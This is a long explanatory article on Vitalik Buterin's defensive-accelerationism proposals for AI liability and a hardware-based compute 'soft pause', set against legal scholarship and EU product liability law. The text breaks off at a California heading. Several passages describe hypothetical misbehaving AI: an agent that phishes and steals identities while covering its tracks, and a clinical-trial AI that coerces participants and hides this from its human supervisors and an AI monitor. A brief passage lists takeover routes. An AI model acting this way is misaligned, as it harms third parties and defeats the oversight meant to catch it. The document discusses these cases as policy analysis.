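# The liability and compute "soft pause" proposals of defensive accelerationism (d/acc)

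## What Buterin proposed, and the problem it answers

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set it out in November 2023. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and the programme favours technologies that help people protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. In January 2025 Buterin addressed a question he had left open: what regulation he would support if dangerous AI were only a few years away. He proposed legal liability for the harm AI causes and, as a fallback, the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

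### d/acc in outline

Defensive accelerationism grew out of Buterin's reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published his "techno-optimist manifesto" a month earlier. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He pointed out that life expectancy had kept rising over a century despite temporary falls during both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, and he concluded that even a decade of delay would do great harm. He disagreed with Andreessen about direction, arguing that some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, that some can reduce the harm others do, and that profit-seeking alone will not lead people to develop the right ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, he compared the situation to being chased by a bear towards a fork in the road, where one branch leads to a bright castle, the other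 leads to a dark one, and the bear catches anyone who stands still.

Buterin wants to accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filtering, quickly made vaccines, software mathematically proven to be free of certain faults, and Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on X. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains why the programme needs defence, decentralisation and acceleration together by considering what goes wrong when one is dropped. Without the preference for defence, attackers keep the advantage, and the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never leaves. Without decentralisation, the central authority itself becomes a danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have started, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge was airborne. Without acceleration,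 people lose the gains of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown pulls ahead. He allowed that slowing down can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far, but thought it could not work forever. The soft pause is itself a slowdown, which he proposed should last one to two years.

Buterin had a little evidence that other people rank these dangers as he does. In 2023 he ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather see one party monopolise a technology too dangerous for general use or see everyone wait ten years for it. Respondents chose the delay by a wide margin, whichever monopolist he named. The people who answer his polls are not a representative sample of the public, but the result fits his later proposal for a delay that applies to everyone.

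### The objection from short timelines

He had offered less on AI itself. He put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 10%, and told 80,000 Hours that the figure had fallen to 8 or 9%, partly because progress had looked slower in the previous year than in the year before. He feared both AI that escapes everyone's control and kills people, and a single organisation that controls AI and, through it, everyone else. He advised building AI as a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent, then connecting people more closely to it, through brain–computer interfaces among other means, until superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is a combination of people and machines. He later conceded that his only proposal for slowing the dangerous kinds of AI had been "vague appeals" to developers not to build them.

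People who work on AI safety criticised that gap, and Buterin called theirs the most compelling argument against his essay. They said the world could build all these defences if it had 50 years, but AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) may be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that air filters in public buildings and hardened software on the world's computers will not be ready in six years, so somebody must also slow down dangerous technology, which means strong regulation that powerful people will dislike.

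Buterin's two proposals address what he called the "least convenient world", in which AI risk is high and dangerous systems are perhaps five years away. He did not claim that we live in that world, and later in the same essay he wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. The case for both proposals therefore depends on that scenario, and by his reasoning, a reader who expects superintelligence to take fifty years has much less need for a pause.

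Forecasters have since moved towards shorter timelines. In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how far AI is accelerating AI research. According to *AI #194*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then made an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 his baseline scenario, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Thezvi thought that people had shifted their views too far, and told readers to also prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal. If Kokotajlo is right, the case for slowing the danger is stronger than it was in January 2025, but measures that take years to install are less likely to be ready in time.

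### Two cautions about regulation

Buterin gave two reasons to distrust rules before naming any he would support. The first is that regulators fit them too closely to the present. His example is SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. It covered developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one (adapting an existing model through further training). The bill would have required them to safety-test their models before release and made them liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 was probably exempt.

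Looking back, Buterin was troubled by the bill's thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained its v3 model, which he counted among the best current models, for $6 million, about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. With models such as OpenAI's o1, costs were also shifting from training to inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. A legislator who had chosen training cost as the sign of danger in early 2024 would have been relying on the wrong measure within a year.

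Buterin also cautioned that militaries are hard to regulate. He thought they were the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, since the history of biological research shows them willing to do frightening things and capable of bad mistakes. Yet a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, so the law won't bind the people he worries about most. He still looked for rules that would run into these two problems least.

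### Liability first, a pause in reserve

Buterin's first proposal concerned liability, or whom an injured party can sue for damage that the law recognises. He distinguished between the user of an AI, the deployer who offers it to users as a service, and the developer who builds it. When a law firm drafts a contract with a chatbot that a software company rents out and an AI laboratory trained, the law firm is the user, the software company is the deployer and the laboratory is the developer. One company can be both deployer and developer. Buterin would place liability mainly on users, with deployers and developers secondarily liable because some users could never pay. He would also extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in the course of causing catastrophic harm.

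Liability addresses Buterin's first caution well. A court looks at the damage, so the law contains no spending threshold to go out of date. Liability also suits d/acc, because people who fear a lawsuit have a reason to buy defences. He mentioned Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to strengthen defences against misinformation. He acknowledged that liability addresses his other caution badly, because it does not reach militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. He also did not want it everywhere, since small innovators benefit from the freedom to work without fear of being sued.

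The soft pause is Buterin's fallback, which he would choose if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. It would limit compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. He wanted to have ready, for a critical period, the "capability" to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years", in order "to buy more time for humanity to prepare". He wrote that the value of those one or two years "should not be overstated", but this appears to be a slip for "understated", since he supported it by claiming that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

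Buterin proposed that governments build the capability for a soft pause now and use it only once near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe. Until then, he argued, its existence would put little burden on developers. The pause is soft because between 1% and 10% of compute would keep running and consumer machines would be exempt. He noted that others had already worked out ways to register AI hardware and verify its location, and he sketched a more advanced method of his own, in which chips for large data centres would stop working unless they received signatures from several international bodies every week.

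Buterin thought this design answered both cautions. A hardware switch that works on all the chips or none makes it hard to spare a favoured army. He also considered hardware a steadier target than training cost, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology. That second point is in tension with his remark about DeepSeek. If a laboratory can match the best models for $6 million, the 1–10% of compute left during a soft pause can still do a good deal. His claim holds better as a comparison, because an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of the machines is weaker than the same AI with all of them, whatever the algorithms.

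### Why he called both measures stopgaps

Buterin wrote that both strategies have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He gave no calculation for this rule of thumb, which is a bolder claim the larger the gap between the two machines. If the supercomputer has 10,000 times the laptop's power, hardware and algorithms together must improve about 6.3-fold every year to close the gap in five years. A 100,000-fold gap requires a tenfold improvement every year, and a 1,000-fold gap requires about fourfold.

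If the rule holds, a dangerous capability that appears in a large data centre in 2030 would reach laptops by 2035. A two-year pause that stopped all progress would move that date to 2037. After that, a switch confined to industrial machines could not stop the copies on laptops. Liability would also weaken, because a person who runs a model at home needs no deployer and may be impossible to find.

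Buterin described three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking our computers, creating a super-plague, or persuading us to trust it or to distrust one another. He matched these with three branches of d/acc: cyber-defence, bio-defence and defence against misinformation. Liability gives people a motive to build these defences and the pause gives them more time to do it, but the lasting protection has to come from the defences.

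### What he has said since

Press reports soon dropped the condition. Coinlive, citing the Chinese-language outlet PANews, reported in January 2025 that Buterin had proposed a global "soft pause button" in place of the race to AGI. It also reported his exchange with a critic, who called the idea naive because nobody would enforce it by military means. Buterin's reply may have been translated into Chinese and back, so its exact wording is uncertain. He agreed that the task was daunting, like almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI, but thought this pause would be easier than others because the hardware enforces it. He argued that governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began, and that a defector would have to spend months manufacturing new chips instead of secretly flipping a few switches. The reply is a good answer to the worry about cheating in a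 crisis, but it does not explain why rival governments would agree to install the switch.

In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Buterin replied on X on 17 December. As reported in Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he said that policymakers and engineers should not slow AI down now, but should build a pause button that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks grow more acute. A moratorium would leave every existing chip running, whereas the button would let building continue but could turn off nearly all computing power. The button had been a fallback in his essay and was now his preferred alternative to a moratorium. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, a syndicated copy of the report, he also worried that limits on large sites could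 hurt smaller, decentralised ones. That would follow only if the limits somehow applied to small sites too, so the paraphrase may have left out a step in his argument.

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause AI development (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

In December 2025 Buterin argued against slowing AI immediately, but his view then softened. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that in October 2026 he backed the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He wrote that restricting what people may do with AI is much less bad than restricting who may use it, and that the world needs all the time it can get to repair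 its software before the strongest cyberattacks arrive. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that he wrote on X on 8 November that a slowdown in "compute hyper-scaling" seemed "quite net good", days after voters in ten American states had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) rejected the idea that safety-minded AI companies should race ahead of the others and then pause among themselves to make their systems safe. At the top of the essay, he wrote that he had "medium confidence in all of this" and that anyone more confident about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

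## Whether users, deployers or developers should pay for harm

Liability gives people a reason to be careful, so its effect depends on whom an injured party can sue. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, is already the default way the United States governs the most advanced AI, although courts and legislatures have yet to settle the details. Buterin would have users pay first, then deployers and developers. Several scholars who study catastrophic harm from AI would start with developers. Buterin and these scholars disagree about who can prevent the harm and who could afford to pay for it.

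### The case for starting with users

Buterin starts with users because they decide what the AI does. A developer trains a general system without knowing what people will ask of it. The same chatbot may draft a contract for one customer and a fraudulent email for another.

Vitalik Buterin also expects user liability to change what companies build. He wants AI to be a "mecha suit" for the mind, which multiplies a person's abilities and keeps responding to that person's wishes. Such a tool would cause a catastrophe only if its user wanted one, whereas a self-sustaining system might go rogue. He expects customers who have to pay for damage to prefer products that stay under their control, and companies to build those products.

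Buterin's remaining reason is that developers who had to pay for harm their customers caused would want to identify and monitor those customers. He fears that companies would keep their models closed, demand proof of identity, shut out large regions of the world, and quietly work with governments to restrict particular people, much as banks sometimes close the accounts of customers whom officials dislike. This would concentrate power over AI in a few companies, which d/acc sets out to avoid. Users already know what they are doing, so making them liable would not create the same need for surveillance.

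### Who can prevent the harm

Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. When someone asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the user is the least-cost avoider, because he can choose not to ask. When a banking assistant sends money to the wrong account, the deployer probably is, because it can add one confirmation step for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to check every transfer.

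Who should pay for harm changes as AI systems do more on their own. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reviewed economic studies of smaller AI harms and reported that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can help prevent harm, but less so as a system becomes more autonomous or as its developer comes to understand it better than they do. Buterin's case for making users liable is therefore strong for tools but much weaker for autonomous agents, the systems he fears most.

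Buterin could answer that user liability will steer the market towards tools, but that depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He does not say which rule he would apply to users.

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities because that is the easiest way to make money, and it covers its tracks so well that a reasonably careful user would not notice. Under negligence, the user would not have to pay for the harm, so he has no reason to choose a more obedient product next time. Strict liability would make him pay, which gives him a reason to avoid autonomous agents,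 but only if he can tell in advance which of them might do this. Users mostly cannot test for such behaviour, but the developer can do so before release. Weil concludes that the developer should pay when neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen the wrong. He helped write this rule into a Rhode Island bill.

### Parties too poor to pay

A party that could easily prevent a harm may not bother if it could never pay for it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he will treat the risk of a $100,000 accident exactly as he would a $30,000 one.

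Let p be the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause, W the party's wealth, and x what the party spends on care, which lowers p. Society does best when the party chooses x to minimise x + p × L. A party that can lose no more than W will instead minimise x + p × min(W, L), where min means whichever is smaller. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the same formula with different letters. Once L is larger than W, a further increase in L has no effect on how much the party spends on care.

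Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm in a given year. The expected harm is $1 million a year. The table shows how much of this each of three parties would bear if the law held that party alone liable.

| Party held liable | Wealth | Expected payment per year | Saving if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $100,000 | $10 | $5 |
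| Deployer | $1 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer | $50 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |

Suppose a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing $500,000 of expected harm. It is worth buying, and a liable developer would buy it. A liable deployer would not, because it would save only $50,000, and a liable user would save only $5. Victims would also recover only a tenth of their losses from the deployer and 1/100,000 from the user.

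Shavell pointed out that limited assets also encourage people to take up dangerous activities. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it would not have to pay for most of them. A small company that deploys a powerful AI agent is in much the same position.

He also found that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability, because a party that takes proper care is not liable under negligence. If the safeguard costs $80,000, the deployer in the table will refuse it under strict liability, where it saves only $50,000. Under negligence, the deployer will buy it if courts regard it as reasonable care, because it then saves the whole $100,000. The user refuses it under both rules. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) showed that this advantage can disappear when care costs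 money, whereas Shavell had treated care as effort. One reason is that a poor defendant who spends money on care has less left to lose in court. The difference is tiny for a deployer with $1 billion.

The problem with negligence is that a court has to know what proper care would have been. Weil notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to check whether an AI company followed established safety practice, but not to ask whether anybody should have built such a system. The choice between negligence and strict liability is still fairly open, because negligence gets more care out of a party with limited money when everyone knows which precautions work, while strict liability gives a rich party a reason to discover new ones.

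### Buterin's reply

Buterin anticipated the objection that users may be ordinary people with little money. He thinks this objection is easy to overstate because, even if some users are too small to sue, the average customer of an AI developer is not. Developers would still want to assure customers that using their products won't expose them to large claims.

Making deployers pay works well for ordinary harm. If an AI system might cost a hospital group $5 million in claims, the group can pay, and it will ask hard questions before it signs, so the developer with the safer product will win the contract. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly finds that market forces already support liability for small risks and for accidents that injure a product's own buyers.

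Holding only customers liable works poorly for a $10 billion harm. Suppose the average customer is a company worth $100 million, which is the most it could pay. If it alone were liable for the risk in the table, its expected payment would be $10,000 a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Adding more customers does not help. If there were 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be the one through whom the catastrophe happens, each would face a 1 in 100 million chance a year of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $1 a year. Together they would pay the developer only $10,000 a year to remove a risk that costs the world $1 million a year. The market would therefore give the developer only a hundredth of the incentive it should have, even if every customer took a $1 risk into account.

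Unintended harm weakens the reply further, because customers can only demand safety that they can recognise, and they have little evidence to judge by when an agent hides its misconduct. Buterin eventually accepted that the objection was valid. He wrote that somebody with the resources to take proper care needs a reason to take it, and that deployers and developers both have a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

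### A tax on control

Buterin proposed a general principle for these secondary parties, "putting a 'tax' on control". People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes". The 20% seems to be an illustration, since he does not explain how anyone would measure a share of control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for attacks and withdraw the model, so it would have to use some of that power to protect the public. A company without such power would not be liable for failing to use it.

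Shavell lists something close to this among his remedies for the judgment-proof problem. The law can extend liability from the person who did the damage to someone connected with him, such as an employer or a parent company. This reduces risk to the extent that the second party has assets at stake and can control what the first one does. Buterin's principle considers control but not wealth, and a small start-up may have complete control over a dangerous agent but be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

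The principle matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. User liability applies to them unchanged. Deployer liability applies when a company hosts an open model for customers, but not when someone runs it at home, because then there is no deployer. Developer liability is harder because the developer cannot patch or recall the copies after publication. If it had to pay for all the harm strangers did with them, it might well stop publishing, which is one of the side effects Buterin wanted to avoid.

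A tax on control would spare the open developer most of that cost, but it would also let a company owe less by publishing a dangerous model instead of keeping it on a server where someone could switch it off. Courts could close part of this gap by treating training and release as acts of control, since a developer chooses what goes into a model and whether to publish it. Moonshot AI made such a choice when it left offensive hacking skills out of its training data, a decision Buterin praised in October 2026.

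Buterin was not very worried that deployer liability would do little about open models. He wrote that the most powerful models will probably be closed, and that if they turn out to be open, deployer liability will do little good but also little harm. He thought the same argument applied to developer liability, and added that users of an open model would at least face the "speed-bump" of having to fine-tune it before it did something its developer had disallowed. This answers the complaint that liability would damage open source, but it doesn't settle who would have both the money and the motive to make a dangerous open model safe.

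### The case for making developers pay

The strongest argument for developer liability is that the people at risk from AI are often not its customers. Someone whose chatbot gives bad advice can switch to a competitor, but switching doesn't help someone whose identity was stolen by a stranger's AI agent. Developers, deployers and users benefit from the system while other people bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers should pay for the resulting harm. He contrasts AI with climate change, where governments can measure and tax each company's emissions but can hardly trace a flood to a particular factory. With AI, it is difficult to measure in advance how much risk each decision creates, but easier to trace a harm to a particular system.

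He prefers strict liability because it doesn't require a court to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also gives companies a reason to go beyond standard practice, which matters when nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. It works without agreement about how dangerous AI is, because a company that thinks the risk is tiny expects to pay very little, and if it is wrong, it will be held liable for the harm.

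Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, that judges would develop the law too slowly, and that reckless companies would ignore it. Weil replied that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can directly subsidise any wider benefits AI brings. He also argued that legislatures could settle the rules before the first big case, and he would require insurance to deal with reckless companies.

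Weil does not address Buterin's fear of surveillance, which is reasonable, because a developer that pays for its customers' crimes has a reason to investigate them. One compromise is to divide liability by intention, as the Rhode Island bill does. Users would pay for harm they intended or should have foreseen, and developers would pay for the rest, so a developer would have more reason to study its system than to investigate its customers. The compromise fails when someone deliberately uses AI to build a weapon and has no money to pay for the harm. Weil thinks that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists made a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open Llama models. If a court agreed, developers would again be under pressure to close their models and check users' identities.

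Developers cannot pay for everything either. Trout asked which of them would survive a $20 billion award, which he chose because it seems to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive easily, since each holds assets worth hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not. OpenAI and Anthropic might, if their investors agreed to put in more money. His figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. He expected the start-ups to end up either far too poor to pay large damages or easily able to pay them.

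To his own surprise, Trout concluded that the inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. They are racing for a market that their investors expect to be enormous, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. This is a problem for every form of liability, because someone who believes that an accident has practically no chance of happening will not be deterred by the damages he would owe, however rich he is.

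### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would bankrupt any company. In Noema, Weil imagined an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would ruin its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even larger. Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind. He proposes to "pull forward" the liability by having courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for near misses. These are smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

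Weil describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the simpler AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

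The aim, he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. By that standard, the $2 billion is enough only if a near miss was certain to happen and come to light. If only one such deployment in ten led to a near miss that came to light, the award would have to be $20 billion.

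The same arithmetic shows roughly when the scheme can work. The deployer in the table has $1 billion and creates $1 million of expected harm a year. If near misses happen once in 100 years, an award of $100 million each time makes it bear the whole risk, and it can afford that. If they happen once in 2,000 years, the award would have to be $2 billion, which would make the deployer judgment-proof again. In general, the ratio of near misses to catastrophes must be at least the ratio of the catastrophic loss to the company's wealth, which is ten to one for this deployer. For the user with $100,000, it is 100,000 to one, so punitive damages cannot repair a system that relies on users alone.

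Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that these punitive awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He adds that near misses may be hard to identify and that courts would estimate the size of the hidden risk erratically. He suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil concedes that current doctrine usually requires malice or recklessness and that courts dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In his own example they are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He also replies that any policy on AI risk requires an estimate of its size, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed.

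A more troubling objection is that companies might prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that his proposal could create this incentive. A developer might, for example, train its system not to commit petty fraud without making it any safer when it has a chance to do something much worse. Weil would have courts give heavy weight to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk, but safety researchers cannot measure that with any confidence.

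### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes companies pay before an accident happens. Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected payment is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful he is, a precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If the insurer can't see this, insurance weakens his incentive to be careful, because the insurer now carries the risk and his premium stays the same whatever he does.

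That condition counts against insuring users. An insurer could judge how carefully millions of people use their chatbots only through the monitoring that Buterin wants to prevent, but it could inspect a handful of developers. Weil would make developers buy more insurance as their models gain more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its system unless it convinced an insurer to cover it or raised enough money from investors to cover itself. Weil still presented this scheme, along with strict liability and punitive damages, in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for 27 February.

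Trout would model AI liability on the nuclear industry's. For catastrophes and near misses, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap well above what it could pay itself, with insurance to match, and nobody else would be liable. He argues that the developers that most underestimate the danger will probably be the most successful, and that insurance premiums would correct their estimates by turning an uncertain future cost into a certain present one. He also expects insurers to act as inspectors, as nuclear insurers do when they send their own engineers into power plants. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body once got a utility's top executives dismissed by telling the utility's board and the government regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

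Weil rejects the nuclear model because of the cap. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear companies could owe and left the public to bear the rest. A cap may make sense for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but he wants AI developers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make their systems safe. The sums in the nuclear treaties are also small compared with the harm those outcomes could cause. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other states, or €1.5 billion altogether. Applying such a system to AI would require agreement on what counts as an "AI incident".

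By 2025 Trout was more cautious about insurance too. He warns against a broad insurance requirement that mostly covers routine risks, and recommends one that covers only catastrophes and applies to a few large developers. The requirement should lead them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not let a company meet it through an insurer it owns alone. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the question, although he states that the company did not fund the research.

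For losses that private insurers can't cover, Trout proposes that governments charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk, and a scoring method would pay people more for honest answers. Because developers have a reason to lie, he suggests excluding a company's own answers when calculating its fee. The money would go to safety research through quadratic funding, a matching scheme Buterin helped to design that gives more public money to projects with many separate contributors. The fee would apply above a threshold of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, which partly addresses Buterin's complaint that fixed spending thresholds go out of date.

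### Harm that no lawsuit can reach

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. Trout notes that governments could not pay after an extinction either, so their guarantees would be worthless. Fees and near-miss awards might still make companies more careful beforehand, but only if someone can quantify the risk or smaller accidents come first. Weil (2024) admits in *The limits of liability* that his scheme fails for dangers that come without warning.

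He also excludes harms that are too diffuse for a lawsuit, such as misinformation about an election. Companies can also increase risk without injuring anyone themselves. If one laboratory publishes details that help its rivals catch up, the leaders may hurry and take less care, but no court would hold the laboratory that published responsible for what the others did. Liability also doesn't pay for safety research that every company can copy, so Weil would fund it with subsidies and prizes.

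Liability would have little effect on governments. Many have legal immunity, and Weil doubts that waiving it would change much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. Liability would also lose most of its force over leading AI laboratories if a state nationalised them. Buterin acknowledged this limit, which applies to the militaries that worry him most.

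Anonymous users escape liability because nobody can find them. If they use a hosted service, the injured party can sue the deployer instead. If they run an open model on their own machines, only the developer is left to sue, and a tax on control would collect little from it after release. Even a successful claim may yield no compensation if the developer is abroad and has no assets in the victim's country. Weil would like a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes it may not be feasible.

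## What the law now makes each party liable for

No legislature has adopted Buterin's proposed order of liability, which puts users first. In most countries, ordinary law already makes people liable for harm they cause deliberately or carelessly, and using an AI makes little difference. Most of the new rules concern the companies that build and sell AI.

### The European Union puts the manufacturer first

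The European Union has gone furthest towards making developers pay. Its product liability rules make manufacturers strictly liable to people hurt by defective products. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 version of these rules covered software. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so the 1985 rules still govern AI systems released earlier.

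The preamble, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that puts its own name on someone else's product or builds a product for its own use. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is also treated as a manufacturer. Many of the businesses Buterin calls deployers are therefore manufacturers under European law.

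Suppose a company sells an insulin pump under its own brand, and the pump's dosing software runs on an AI lab's model. If a defect in the model causes an overdose, the patient, who is the user, owes nothing and can claim full compensation from either company. The two companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

The result is less certain if a chatbot merely gives bad advice about insulin, because the directive does not count information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Courts have yet to decide whether to treat a chatbot's answer like the column or like the pump.

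An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. This is hard when the fault lies inside a neural network, so the directive makes it easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

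A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. AI developers will probably rely on it, since researchers understand little of what happens inside large models. But a manufacturer that keeps control of its product after the sale is liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This rule comes close to Buterin's "tax on control".

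The directive departs from Buterin's order of liability when someone else contributes to the harm. If a criminal exploits a defect in an AI system, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although it may try to recover some of it from the criminal. This gives developers some reason to watch their customers, as Buterin feared.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction of data they don't use professionally. A bank that loses $10 million because an AI agent sent money to the wrong accounts cannot claim. The 1985 rules let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at no less than €70 million, and the directive removes that option.

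### Open models and an abandoned directive

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it non-commercially. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for that product. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity even if the software is free, according to a chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. The position of a company like Meta is less clear, because it gives its Llama models away but may profit from their popularity in other ways.

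This exemption is roughly what Buterin wanted for open developers, but it depends on whether they publish a model commercially, not on whether they still control it. A company that publishes a model for commercial reasons may be liable for copies it can't recall, while a volunteer who publishes an equally dangerous one is not. A start-up that earns nothing from a hosted service is still likely to be liable.

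In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and professional users of high-risk AI systems to disclose information about them. If a defendant had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

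The withdrawal left careless users, and deployers who do not count as manufacturers, under the separate fault rules of the 27 member states. The EU has therefore harmonised liability for the companies Buterin would hold secondarily liable, but not for the users he would hold liable first.

### California removes one defence

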